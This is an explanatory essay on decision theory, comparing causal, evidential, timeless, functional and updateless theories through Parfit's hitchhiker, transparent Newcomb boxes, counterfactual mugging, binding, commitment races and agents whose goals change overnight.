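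The bias is clearer for work than for money. In a 2015 experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues, participants gave later effort about 89% of the weight of immediate effort, and later money about 97% of the weight of immediate money. Dean adds that someone who plans to eat an apple but then takes chocolate is not necessarily inconsistent, because she may have since learned that she is short of sugar.

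Evidence about personal rules outside the laboratory is less direct. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey in which 37% of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said their spending would rise a great deal without it. This suggests that people value such rules, but the evidence relies on respondents' guesses about what they would do without a budget. Such guesses can be far off. Dean reports a study of gym members who expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.5 times.

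### Did Mowshowitz need TDT?

Readers of his account offered simpler explanations. Anyone who plans ahead can see that the real choice is between two habits, and that a daily snack adds up to a lot of weight over a year. A follower of CDT can also compare the two habits and adopt the better one if choosing it now will affect what she does later.

His question may also have worked by making the benefit easier to imagine. Future health is usually vague and distant, but he pictured getting the full benefit that afternoon, which made it easier to compare with a snack. Someone could do this without having heard of TDT, as Mowshowitz did when he gave up the garlic knots. He only later recognized his reasoning in Yudkowsky's summary of the theory.

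He also cut his meals from three a day to two and weighed himself daily, with stricter rules whenever his weight rose. He credited his success partly to unusually strong willpower and a liking for rules. We can't tell from his story how much TDT contributed apart from these other things.

Planning alone doesn't explain why he kept to the plan, since the saver had a plan too. A belief that he would repeat today's choice could explain it, but that belief could have worked in Ainslie's way, by making each refusal a precedent he would remember. Bénabou and Tirole quote Ainslie's remark that patients who record their lapses tend to have fewer of them. If this is right, it favours an explanation based on memory, because a record makes a lapse harder to forget but doesn't make one day's reasoning more like another's.

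## A later self who already has the benefit: Parfit's hitchhiker

On every day but the last, the dieter can still hope to gain something from the days ahead. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which a person has nothing left to gain when the time comes to keep the bargain. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around could take her home, but he wants a reward and she has no money with her. She can promise to pay when they arrive, but by then she will be safe, and paying will gain her nothing.

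In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the traveller will die without the ride, and the driver asks for $1,000. He can't enforce the debt, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy and takes her only if he expects her to pay. According to Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, the case also assumes that the traveller cares only about getting home and keeping her money, not about promises or gratitude, and that she cannot commit herself irrevocably while she is in the desert. If guilt would bother her more than losing $1,000, she would prefer to pay and there would be no puzzle.

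Parfit supposed that a blush or a tone of voice would reveal what the traveller believed she would do. Other philosophers have written similar stories about people whose dispositions or intentions are visible to others. Greene argues that these are all the same case and that only reliable prediction matters. A traveller may sincerely promise to pay and then change her mind at her front door, and a driver who foresees this will leave her behind.

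To predict her well, the driver has to work out what she will conclude when she reasons about paying in town. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent facing an accurate predictor in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. The twins' pact might extend to the hitchhiker in this way, although the driver only models her reasoning and doesn't reason as she does.

### How accurate the driver has to be

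Let dying be worth −1,000,000, paying −1,000, and getting home for free 0. Suppose the driver predicts correctly with probability *p*, whether or not the traveller would pay.

EU(being a payer) = −1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p)

EU(being a non-payer) = −1,000,000p

The two are equal when *p* is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. Above that, payers do better on average. At 51%, a payer can expect −490,510 and a non-payer −510,000. At 99%, the figures are −10,990 and −990,000.

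The threshold is so low because the ride is worth a thousand times its price. If the driver asked for $500,000, being a payer would be better only if he was right more than two-thirds of the time.

### The choice in town

Suppose the traveller follows CDT and has arrived. Nothing she does now can affect the rescue, so she compares −1,000 with 0 and keeps her money.

An agent that follows EDT keeps its money too, although it would cooperate with its twin. The twin's choice was still unknown, so cooperating was evidence that the twin would cooperate. The traveller already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying gives her no further evidence of that and only leaves her $1,000 poorer. If either agent can foresee in the desert that it won't pay in town, it can't honestly say that it will, and the driver will probably leave it there.

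FDT gives the opposite verdict because it uses what the agent has seen only to pick out which node to set. This restriction made no difference to the twins, but it decides the traveller's case. The node represents what her procedure outputs when she is in town, and arrows run from it to both her act and the driver's prediction. Setting it to "pay" makes the rescue 99% likely, and setting it to "keep the money" makes it 1% likely. At the cash machine, she therefore compares −10,990 with −990,000 and pays.

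An agent that follows UDT reaches the same conclusion more directly. It carries out the policy that looked best before the journey began, which was to pay.

In both calculations, a traveller who is plainly alive gives weight to dying in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think an agent should allow that, if it had acted differently, it might have observed something different. So besides a shared computation, the pact with the driver requires a traveller who is willing to choose as though she had not yet learned that she has the benefit.

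### Two transparent boxes

A variant of Newcomb's problem removes the hitchhiker's danger and debt of gratitude. Both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full.

If you take both boxes whenever the larger prize is missing, the payoffs are as follows.

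| What you do on seeing both boxes full | If she predicts correctly (99%) | If she is wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that follows FDT compares the figures in the last column and leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see the million. Agents that follow CDT or EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find the million missing. Gibbard and Harper used a similar case in the 1970s to show that evidential agents can end up poor too.

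Yudkowsky and Soares say that leaving the $1,000 is precisely equivalent to paying the driver, yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that people picture death in the desert most vividly in the hitchhiker case and the visible cash in the box case, or that cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust. This conclusion weakens the case for paying as well as the case against it, since the feeling that the traveller should pay may come from gratitude, which we are supposed to ignore in the example.

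The transparent boxes are also awkward for EDT in a way that they aren't for CDT. With the prize hidden, an evidential agent takes one box, though it knows that it would want both if it looked, whatever it saw. It would pay for a blindfold. Agents that follow CDT take both boxes and agents that follow FDT take one, whether or not they can see inside. (Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reads the evidential agent's reversal as a change in its preferences.)

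An agent that follows FDT doesn't always pay. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, agents that follow CDT or EDT pay. An agent that follows FDT refuses, because an agent that would refuse will probably never receive the threat.

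If, out of every 10,000 agents who would refuse, she wrongly expects 9 to pay, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses, even when it knows that she has made such a mistake and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 1 in 1,000, it would pay.

### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists agree that only payers survive, but they usually reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the driver rewards irrational people. Greene answers that the driver responds only to what he expects the traveller to do, whether or not it is rational. A causal agent who would suffer terribly from guilt if she kept the money will rationally pay, so the driver takes her. If the same agent were likely to keep the money anyway, against her own interests, he would leave her.

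A better reply draws on *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, where Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) argues that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. "Accept the ride, then pay" may be the best plan, but the traveller is never in a position to choose the whole plan, because she can't yet pay in the desert and the ride is over by the time she is in town.

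Schwarz is responding to a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You face a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box. Before you see what is inside, you must also bet on whether she predicted correctly. If you bet that she did, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she didn't, you win $75 or lose $25. Here are two of the four possible plans.

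| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, then bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, then bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan pays $50 more in either column, so a causal agent choosing between whole plans would reject the first. But an agent that makes the two choices one after the other will bet that the predictor was right, because the predictor nearly always is. After making that bet, the agent can reasonably take one box. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that follows the first plan, and sees no fault in the difference between choosing step by step and choosing a whole plan, because the agent never controls both choices at once.

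This shows that a causal theorist can give a principled reason for separating the best plan from the best act. The separation does no harm in Ahmed's case, but it does in the hitchhiker's, where an agent who chooses step by step usually dies. In Ahmed's case, with a reliable predictor, such an agent usually leaves with $125, while one who follows the other plan usually loses $25.

### Satan's Apple

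Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that even a foreseeable disaster need not be the fault of the agent's decision theory. Their cases have no predictor. In one, Eve loses Eden if she accepts infinitely many pieces of Satan's apple.

The first piece is half the apple, and taking it makes her better off by 0.5 no matter which other pieces she takes. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. She takes them all and loses Eden, yet there was no piece she should have refused, given that she took the rest.

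Being able to bind herself to stopping would save her. Strictly, no stopping point is best, because stopping after 101 pieces is slightly better than stopping after 100, and so on. Meacham deals with this by letting the agent choose any plan that comes close enough to the limit.

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a similar story about Donald Trump in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven later for one day in Hell now, and repeats the offer every evening. He accepts each time and spends eternity in Hell.

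Arntzenius and colleagues consider the objection that each choice was rational but the pattern was not. They reply that people face one decision at a time, so a rule about whole sequences would give them no motive to act differently at any particular moment. An agent whose every choice is rational meets the requirements of decision theory, but it lacks the ability to bind itself.

Philosophers often try to show that preferences are irrational by describing a money pump, a series of trades that would drain the agent's money. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that Eve is open to a money pump, though her preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves her problem, money-pump arguments are invalid. That would help the causal theorist, because a sure loss would no longer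 prove that an agent is irrational.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns the defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle, and reports that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne confirmed it as their view. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The hitchhiker case seems to qualify, because a causal agent who could take a drug in the desert that made her pay later would take it, and the driver would give her a ride.

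Meacham first shows that the principle would help EDT more than CDT. In a case from Arntzenius, you bet on ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

Causal agents ignore her and back the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7. Evidential agents back the Red Sox, for an expected loss of $7, because that bet pays more if they win ($2 rather than $1) and loses less if they don't ($1 rather than $2). Causal theorists can use this case to show that evidential agents aren't always richer. But an evidential agent who could bind herself beforehand would back the Yankees, so the principle would excuse her loss.

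A CDT agent that could bind itself would still not avoid every loss. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her prediction before the agent was born. No commitment the agent makes can affect that prediction, so the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

Meacham's main objection is that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision from one who can't. Using the principle to defend a bad result in one situation means appealing to how well the agent would have done in another. He compares this to excusing CDT in Death in Damascus because the agent would have been fine with a coin that Death couldn't predict. A theory should give good advice to people who don't have such a coin, just as it should to people who aren't omniscient.

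Greene illustrates the point with the example of charm. A traveller who could charm the driver into helping her would get home whether or not he predicted that she would pay, but nobody would conclude that causal agents die in the desert because they lack charm.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If no decision rule could avoid a loss without binding, the loss would not count against any particular rule. But some rules do avoid it, and he constructs one that he calls cohesive decision theory. It scores complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision the agent might face:

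CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here *s* is a strategy, and ic and iu are the agent's initial degrees of belief and initial utilities. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation, so it acts as it would have bound itself to act. Under this rule, Eve may stop after a finite number of pieces. Under the evidential version of the rule, you leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, as you would under UDT.

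The rule doesn't require the agent to have made a resolution. This is an advantage over Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it resolved to. As Greene notes, an agent that learns of a prediction only after it was made has had no chance to make a resolution beforehand. Philosophers also dispute whether an earlier intention gives the later self any reason to act on it.

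Meacham concedes that his rule has odd results. For example, an alcoholic enjoys a bar's atmosphere but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. Scoring plans as if the agent will follow them leads to bad choices when she won't. Even so, his argument defeats the Binding Principle as a general excuse, because the hitchhiker can avoid death without any new options. The argument doesn't show that paying is rational, and a causal theorist can still hold that she makes a mistake in town by following the rules that save her.

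### A causal agent that rewrites itself

A causal agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure has the same reason to do so before crossing the desert as she had before the copying. Suppose she learns on Monday that she will make the journey on Tuesday. A driver who studies her on Tuesday will be studying whatever procedure she adopted on Monday, so CDT recommends adopting one that will make her pay him.

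A second driver decided on Sunday whether to help her, after studying in detail how she thinks and predicting whether she would pay him. Nothing she does on Monday can affect his prediction. By her causal calculation, a procedure that pays him would cost her $1,000 if he rescues her and gain her nothing. She therefore writes a procedure that pays the first driver but not the second. If the second driver understood her well on Sunday, he foresaw this and will leave her in the desert.

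The rewritten agent therefore acts like a follower of FDT only with people who predict it after the change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should abandon CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for those already under way. An evidential agent that didn't yet know on Monday what the second driver had decided would make no such exception, because becoming someone who pays him would be evidence that he had predicted it would pay.

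Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if an agent following it would choose to replace it. As far as they know, an agent following FDT would never do this in fair problems, where outcomes depend on what an agent chooses rather than on which theory it uses. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time.

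Meacham points out that wanting your later self to follow a different rule doesn't necessarily mean your own rule is faulty. Someone who has seen a coin land heads, and knows she will forget it before she can bet, may want her later self to bet on heads regardless. But the hitchhiker forgets nothing and wants the same things throughout, so a causal theorist can't use this excuse here.

### Commitment instead of rational choice

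If everyone agrees that the traveller should make herself someone who pays, the remaining disagreement may be about words. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that FDT and UDT describe what an agent should commit itself to and leave open which acts are rational, so they are not rivals to CDT and EDT. The post invites readers to make a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance.

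At the cash machine, a traveller who has made this commitment thinks that paying is irrational. She pays anyway because she has become the kind of person who pays, which is also why the driver picked her up. The post compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early and then getting up even though you no longer feel like it.

The post tests the idea on a case adapted from MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right one will cover her living room in glitter, which will take her hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there only if he expected her to take the right box on seeing it. Under FDT, she should take the left box and burn, because a person who would take the left box even on seeing a bomb in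 it almost certainly finds it empty and avoids the cleaning.

MacAskill considers this a decisive objection to FDT. On the commitment view, burning to death is the result of extraordinarily bad luck under a policy that was good in advance, and nobody has to call it rational. The post leaves open whether a real person could keep such a commitment.

The proposal makes the hitchhiker case easier to accept, but it changes the kind of pact involved. The traveller now pays because she committed to it earlier, which is a form of binding by resolve. If the driver mistakenly rescues a traveller who never made the commitment and would not have paid, that traveller has nothing to honour in town, whereas under UDT she should still pay. Like the causal agent's rewriting, the commitment also comes too late to affect predictions already made. The post argues that this hardly matters for people, because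 nobody has been predicting them closely enough.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objects in a reply to the post that it gives up too much. Dai thinks the meaning of "rational" matters more than making the theories' recommendations easier to accept. Dai sees no sense in conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational when a more elegant account, on which they should simply do what is rational at all times, has not been ruled out. The post's author suggests that rationality could have two parts, one for choice and one for commitment. Dai worries that a compromise made to win people over will leave them with a confused concept that is hard to correct later. The author doesn't hold the commitment view, and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it is meant to set aside.

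Parfit took the other side of this dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), in which he renewed his attack on Gauthier's argument that acting rationally requires acting morally. The title's "rational irrationality" is the idea that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally.

Calling the payment irrational could affect whether the traveller gets home. If she believes it is irrational, she has a reason to look for a way out of her commitment when she reaches the cash machine. A driver who is good at predicting people will take that into account when he decides whether to give her a lift. She would have no such reason if she believed that paying was rational.

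## Copies that have learned different things

The hitchhiker got home because she was someone who would pay, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing for it. A predictor you know to be honest tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have given her $100 on tails. On tails, she asks you for the $100. She explains all this only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never see her again.

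Before the toss, it was worth being someone who would pay:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If you would refuse to pay, you neither pay nor receive anything, so refusing was worth $0. But now that you have seen tails, paying leaves you $100 worse off than refusing.

You can think of this as a pact between two copies of yourself, one who sees tails and pays, and one who sees heads and collects. They started with the same beliefs and reason alike, but the tails copy loses its reason to pay once it learns how the coin landed. The identical twins didn't have this problem because they saw the same things.

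*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent problem that uses only a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs are set so that he does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

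Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. An Alice with a low card therefore has to give up 25 cents to protect an Alice with a high one. People do something similar when they refuse to answer a harmless question so that their refusal won't reveal anything when the answer is embarrassing.

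Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay the predictor once they have seen tails. But like the hitchhiker in the desert, both might have committed beforehand to paying.

### Ranking policies by the prior

Wei Dai first set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with counterfactual mugging as the opening example. As with the absent-minded driver, Dai models the world as a program that runs the agent's program, S, at certain points. The input to S contains all the agent's memories and everything the agent has sensed. S chooses an output by working out how the world program would run if S returned each possible output for that input.

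In the mugging, the world program has two runs, each weighted one half. In the tails run, the predictor asks S for the money. In the heads run, she works out what S would have done on tails. If the agent starts with $100, paying leaves it with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. S therefore pays, even though its input shows that the coin landed tails.

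S still uses the input to select which part of its policy to carry out, but the input doesn't remove the heads run from the calculation. The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

An agent that never updates can still learn, as Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left. After one red ball, the agent says 4/9, just as someone who updated would. What it says then affects its score only in the runs where the first ball is red, so including the other runs in the calculation doesn't change the best answer. In the mugging, what the agent does on tails affects what happens on heads, so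 updating and not updating lead to different choices.

An agent that chooses a policy instead of an act will still refuse to pay if it compares policies after updating on tails, because "pay on tails" is then worth −$100 and "refuse on tails" is worth $0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) therefore treats not conditioning on observations as essential, and uses the name "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

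### Is it rational to pay?

One commenter on Nesov's post tries to make paying seem natural with an example. The last two tickets for a lottery with a $10,000 prize are on sale at $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay him back. But as another commenter notes, you have a long relationship with Bob and want him to do such favours again, and neither is true of the predictor. Bob also didn't make your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him, as the predictor does.

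Another argument, from a later LessWrong discussion, uses a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way always gain $9,900, while those who would refuse either way get nothing.

This is a good reason to pay in the symmetrical version, but it doesn't settle whether to pay in Nesov's original. If you reason the same way on heads as on tails, paying now means you would also have paid on the other side, so you do receive the $10,000. You can accept that argument while caring only about what actually happens. In Nesov's version, you would receive the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way, and you know it didn't.

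Some critics of UDT reject it for this reason. They care about the real world and see no point in choosing by odds they now know are out of date. Dai finds it puzzling that, on that view, the earlier self would want to bind the later one. The later self has the same values and knows more, so overruling it ought to be a mistake. The critics answer that the later self has different incentives because of what it has learned. Neither side can settle the dispute by comparing results, since UDT does better on average over both sides of the coin but worse on the side that came up.

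### Why TDT refuses

A TDT agent refuses to pay, even though it chooses as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere. The formula Yudkowsky gave in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calculates what would follow from each output given the rest of the universe, which includes the fact that the coin landed tails. If the output is "pay", the predictor forecasts payment, but on tails her forecast earns the agent nothing, so paying only leaves it $100 poorer.

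Yudkowsky nevertheless counts Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. The hitchhiker's rescue depends on the output of her decision algorithm, whereas the coin in counterfactual mugging stays tails whatever the agent imagines doing.

Yudkowsky thought that an agent able to rewrite itself would make itself pay if it expected such offers, but he had no general theory that implied it should. In the same post, he said that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of TDT's open problems. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined and reports Yudkowsky's argument that you should pay if the offer comes up repeatedly. That argument doesn't depend on TDT, because when offers repeat, paying now could cause you to receive money later.

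As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that updates may also pay if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation, since seeing tails then doesn't prove that the real coin landed tails. It wouldn't have this reason to pay if the predictor had studied it without simulating it. FDT pays in either case, because it uses the observation only to pick out which node to set.

### Two copies with different numbers

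In 2010, Dai found that the original version of UDT could still fail to coordinate an agent with its own copy. Suppose a machine copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

There are four possible policies.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
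| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time. Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer either option, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

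Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, first compares the four complete policies without using the copy's number. Two of them tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, perhaps by taking the first one listed. Each copy then applies that policy to its own number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

With *x* for the agent's input, *a* for an act and *f* for a policy, the difference is:

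UDT 1.0: choose the *a* that maximizes E(U | S(x) = a)

UDT 1.1: choose the *f* that maximizes E(U | S = f), then do f(x)

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the expected utility of a policy as follows:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over every possible history *E* of the world. M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is the history's utility. The calculation uses no input, so the agent can do it once and look up its answers after that.

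The revision also helps when the best plan requires the same act from both copies. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers the agent a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent following UDT 1.0 takes the $10 if it expects that it would have done so after the other result. It can get stuck with that choice, just as the absent-minded driver can get stuck with a bad plan that no single change improves. An agent following UDT 1.1 always takes the $20.

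The identical twins couldn't earn a reward for pressing different buttons, but copies with different information can if they choose a policy before using that information. Dai's repair is straightforward only when all the agents have the same program and preferences. Shared reasoning hadn't been enough to coordinate even these two copies, so Dai doubted that it could always lead different agents to a fair outcome.

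### Which prior?

An updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its prior. In the original mugging, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is above about 1%. Another comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* adds a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. You have a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and the first predictor otherwise. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

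Suppose *p* was 50%, and you open the box to find the first predictor, who tosses tails and asks for $100. Under UDT you should refuse, because refusing was worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475. If *p* was 10%, you should pay. Although you see the same thing in both cases, the right answer depends on how likely you once thought you were to meet someone else.

Cole Wyeth asks in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* how far back this prior should go. Other agents might have studied the agent's design before deciding whether to create it, which is a reason to use a prior from before it existed. But such a prior would contain almost no information about the universe. A prior from the time of the agent's creation is more sensible, but the agent still knows very little at that point, and a mistaken belief could govern its choices forever.

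Wyeth is more worried about mathematical beliefs. The predictor could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, asking for $100 if it is odd and paying $10,000 if it is even. An agent that initially gave odd and even equal probability should pay even after calculating that the digit is odd, for the benefit of a world that is mathematically impossible. Wyeth thinks an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

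Wyeth suggests letting an agent that follows EDT choose policies using everything it currently knows. It could then prepare for problems it expects, but it would have no reason to pay after a coin toss it hadn't foreseen. It would also be binding itself, which UDT was supposed to make unnecessary. The alternative is a prior under which nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent has learned a good deal, but Wyeth doesn't know how to construct one.

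Demski and Garrabrant raise a related problem in *Embedded Agency*. UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and sometimes thinks of new possibilities, which it could not have used its prior to plan for.

### Learning or keeping the pact

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that these difficulties come from a trade-off no agent can avoid. An agent that lets the digit of pi affect its choices can use the digit wherever that helps, for instance to answer a quiz question, but the version that finds an odd digit will then stop cooperating with the version that would have found an even one. An agent that ignores the digit keeps the pact but loses the benefit of knowing the digit.

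Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn the digit and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, using it in the quiz and disregarding it when the predictor asks for money. Soto agrees that this works when the agent can tell in advance where the information will help and where it will hurt, but usually it can't. It has to decide, using only its current beliefs, how far its future acts should depend on what it learns. Many positions lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and Soto knows of no rule that picks the right one for every agent.

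An agent that follows UDT can still learn, but UDT limits what it can do with what it learns. If its prior left out something important or assigned badly wrong probabilities, later evidence may not correct its policy.

### When the priors differ

Copies that learn different things after the copying can still go back to the prior they shared. If they never shared one, UDT 1.1 can fail even in Dai's simple game. Suppose copy 1 started out believing that the prize is slightly larger when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, while copy 2 started out believing that it is slightly larger when those choices are swapped. Each copy follows the policy it prefers, so both choose A. They match and get nothing, although either policy would have won if both copies had followed it.

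Soto's main example is Chicken, in which a mismatch can be much worse. Two agents each either demand a prize or give way. An agent that demands while the other gives way gets 2, and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 1. If both demand, they fight and each loses 10. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own does better by demanding if it thinks the other is more than about 91% likely to give way.

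If each agent starts out 95% sure that the other will give way, it calculates an expected payoff of 1.4 for demanding and 0.95 for giving way. Both therefore commit to demanding, and each loses 10. Exact copies that knew they were copies would avoid this, because each would compare the payoff of 1 if both give way with the −10 if both demand.

If an agent waits and gives way when it sees the other demand the prize, the other can exploit this by demanding first. So each agent has a reason to commit early, before it learns anything about the other that might make it back down. Researchers call this a commitment race. Because of this, Soto doubts that highly capable AI systems would easily coordinate just by being updateless.

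### Dai's later doubts

Dai has since become much less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists open problems, including commitment races, and is unsure whether the theory is on the right track. UDT assumes that an agent can work out from its own source code how its decisions relate to those of others. People can't do this, and Dai doesn't know how they should reason about such relations.

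Another problem arises when a few CDT agents are hidden in a population that mostly follows TDT or UDT. If agents meet in random pairs for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the majority cooperate because they will probably meet each other. The few CDT agents defect and do better than everyone else. Dai described a small version in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. A TDT program that has an even chance of meeting another TDT program or a CDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and a CDT program paired with it gets 6.

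Dai's list also includes indexical values, which depend on who or where the agent is. Suppose a machine is about to copy you, and a coin will decide which copy the predictor asks for $100. She will give the other copy $10,000 if she expects the first to pay. Before the copying, you would want the first copy to pay, since you could turn out to be either. Afterwards, if each copy wants money only for itself, the first has nothing to gain by paying, because the $10,000, though real this time, goes to the other. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent's values make no reference to "me", so the first copy should care about the other's money as much as its own. Dai points out that people do seem to have indexical values, and doesn't know how UDT should handle them.

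## An agent whose goals change overnight

UDT assumes that an agent's values stay the same whatever it learns. Paul Christiano imagines a creature that breaks this assumption. It pursues its goals rationally each day, but gets new ones at midnight. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as possible, on Tuesday it wants joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it wants something else.

On Monday the creature wants to prevent the change, because nobody will work on art once Tuesday comes. But on Tuesday it can pursue joy without being irrational, and it has no special reason to return to Monday's projects. Christiano thinks the choice between calling the creature one agent and calling it a sequence of agents, one for each day, is a matter of wording. The dieter and her later selves at least shared a wish to be healthy, while Monday's self and Tuesday's self may have no goals in common.

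The two selves could still do each other favours that take little effort. On Monday, for instance, the creature could spend an hour between paintings hiring musicians for Tuesday. But nothing Tuesday's self does can influence what Monday's self did. Christiano sees two reasons the selves might cooperate anyway.

Tuesday's decision about helping Wednesday may be correlated with Monday's decision about helping Tuesday. If the correlation is strong enough, and preventing the change of goals would take a lot of resources, Tuesday's self does best to leave Wednesday's self in a good position. Monday's self may also have predicted what Tuesday's self would do. If Monday's self predicts well enough, Tuesday's self does best to do something in return for Monday's preparations, perhaps by making some art.

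Two strangers whose choices were linked in the same way would have just as much reason to cooperate, because neither of these reasons depends on the selves belonging to the same agent.

### A chain of days

Christiano gives no figures, so suppose that helping tomorrow's project sets today's project back 1 unit and advances tomorrow's by 3. If every self helps, a self in the middle of the sequence gains 3 from the previous self's help and loses 1 by helping the next, for a net gain of 2.

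| What Tuesday's self knows | If it helps Wednesday | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only that its choice will match Monday's | 2 | 0 |
| Monday's self helped | 2 | 3 |
| Monday's self didn't help | −1 | 0 |

In the top row, Tuesday's self helping Wednesday's is evidence that Monday's self helped too. Each self loses 1 by helping and gains 3 by being helped, so helping is worthwhile if it raises the probability of Monday's help by more than a third. But once Tuesday's self knows what happened on Monday, it gains nothing by helping Wednesday's self and still loses 1.

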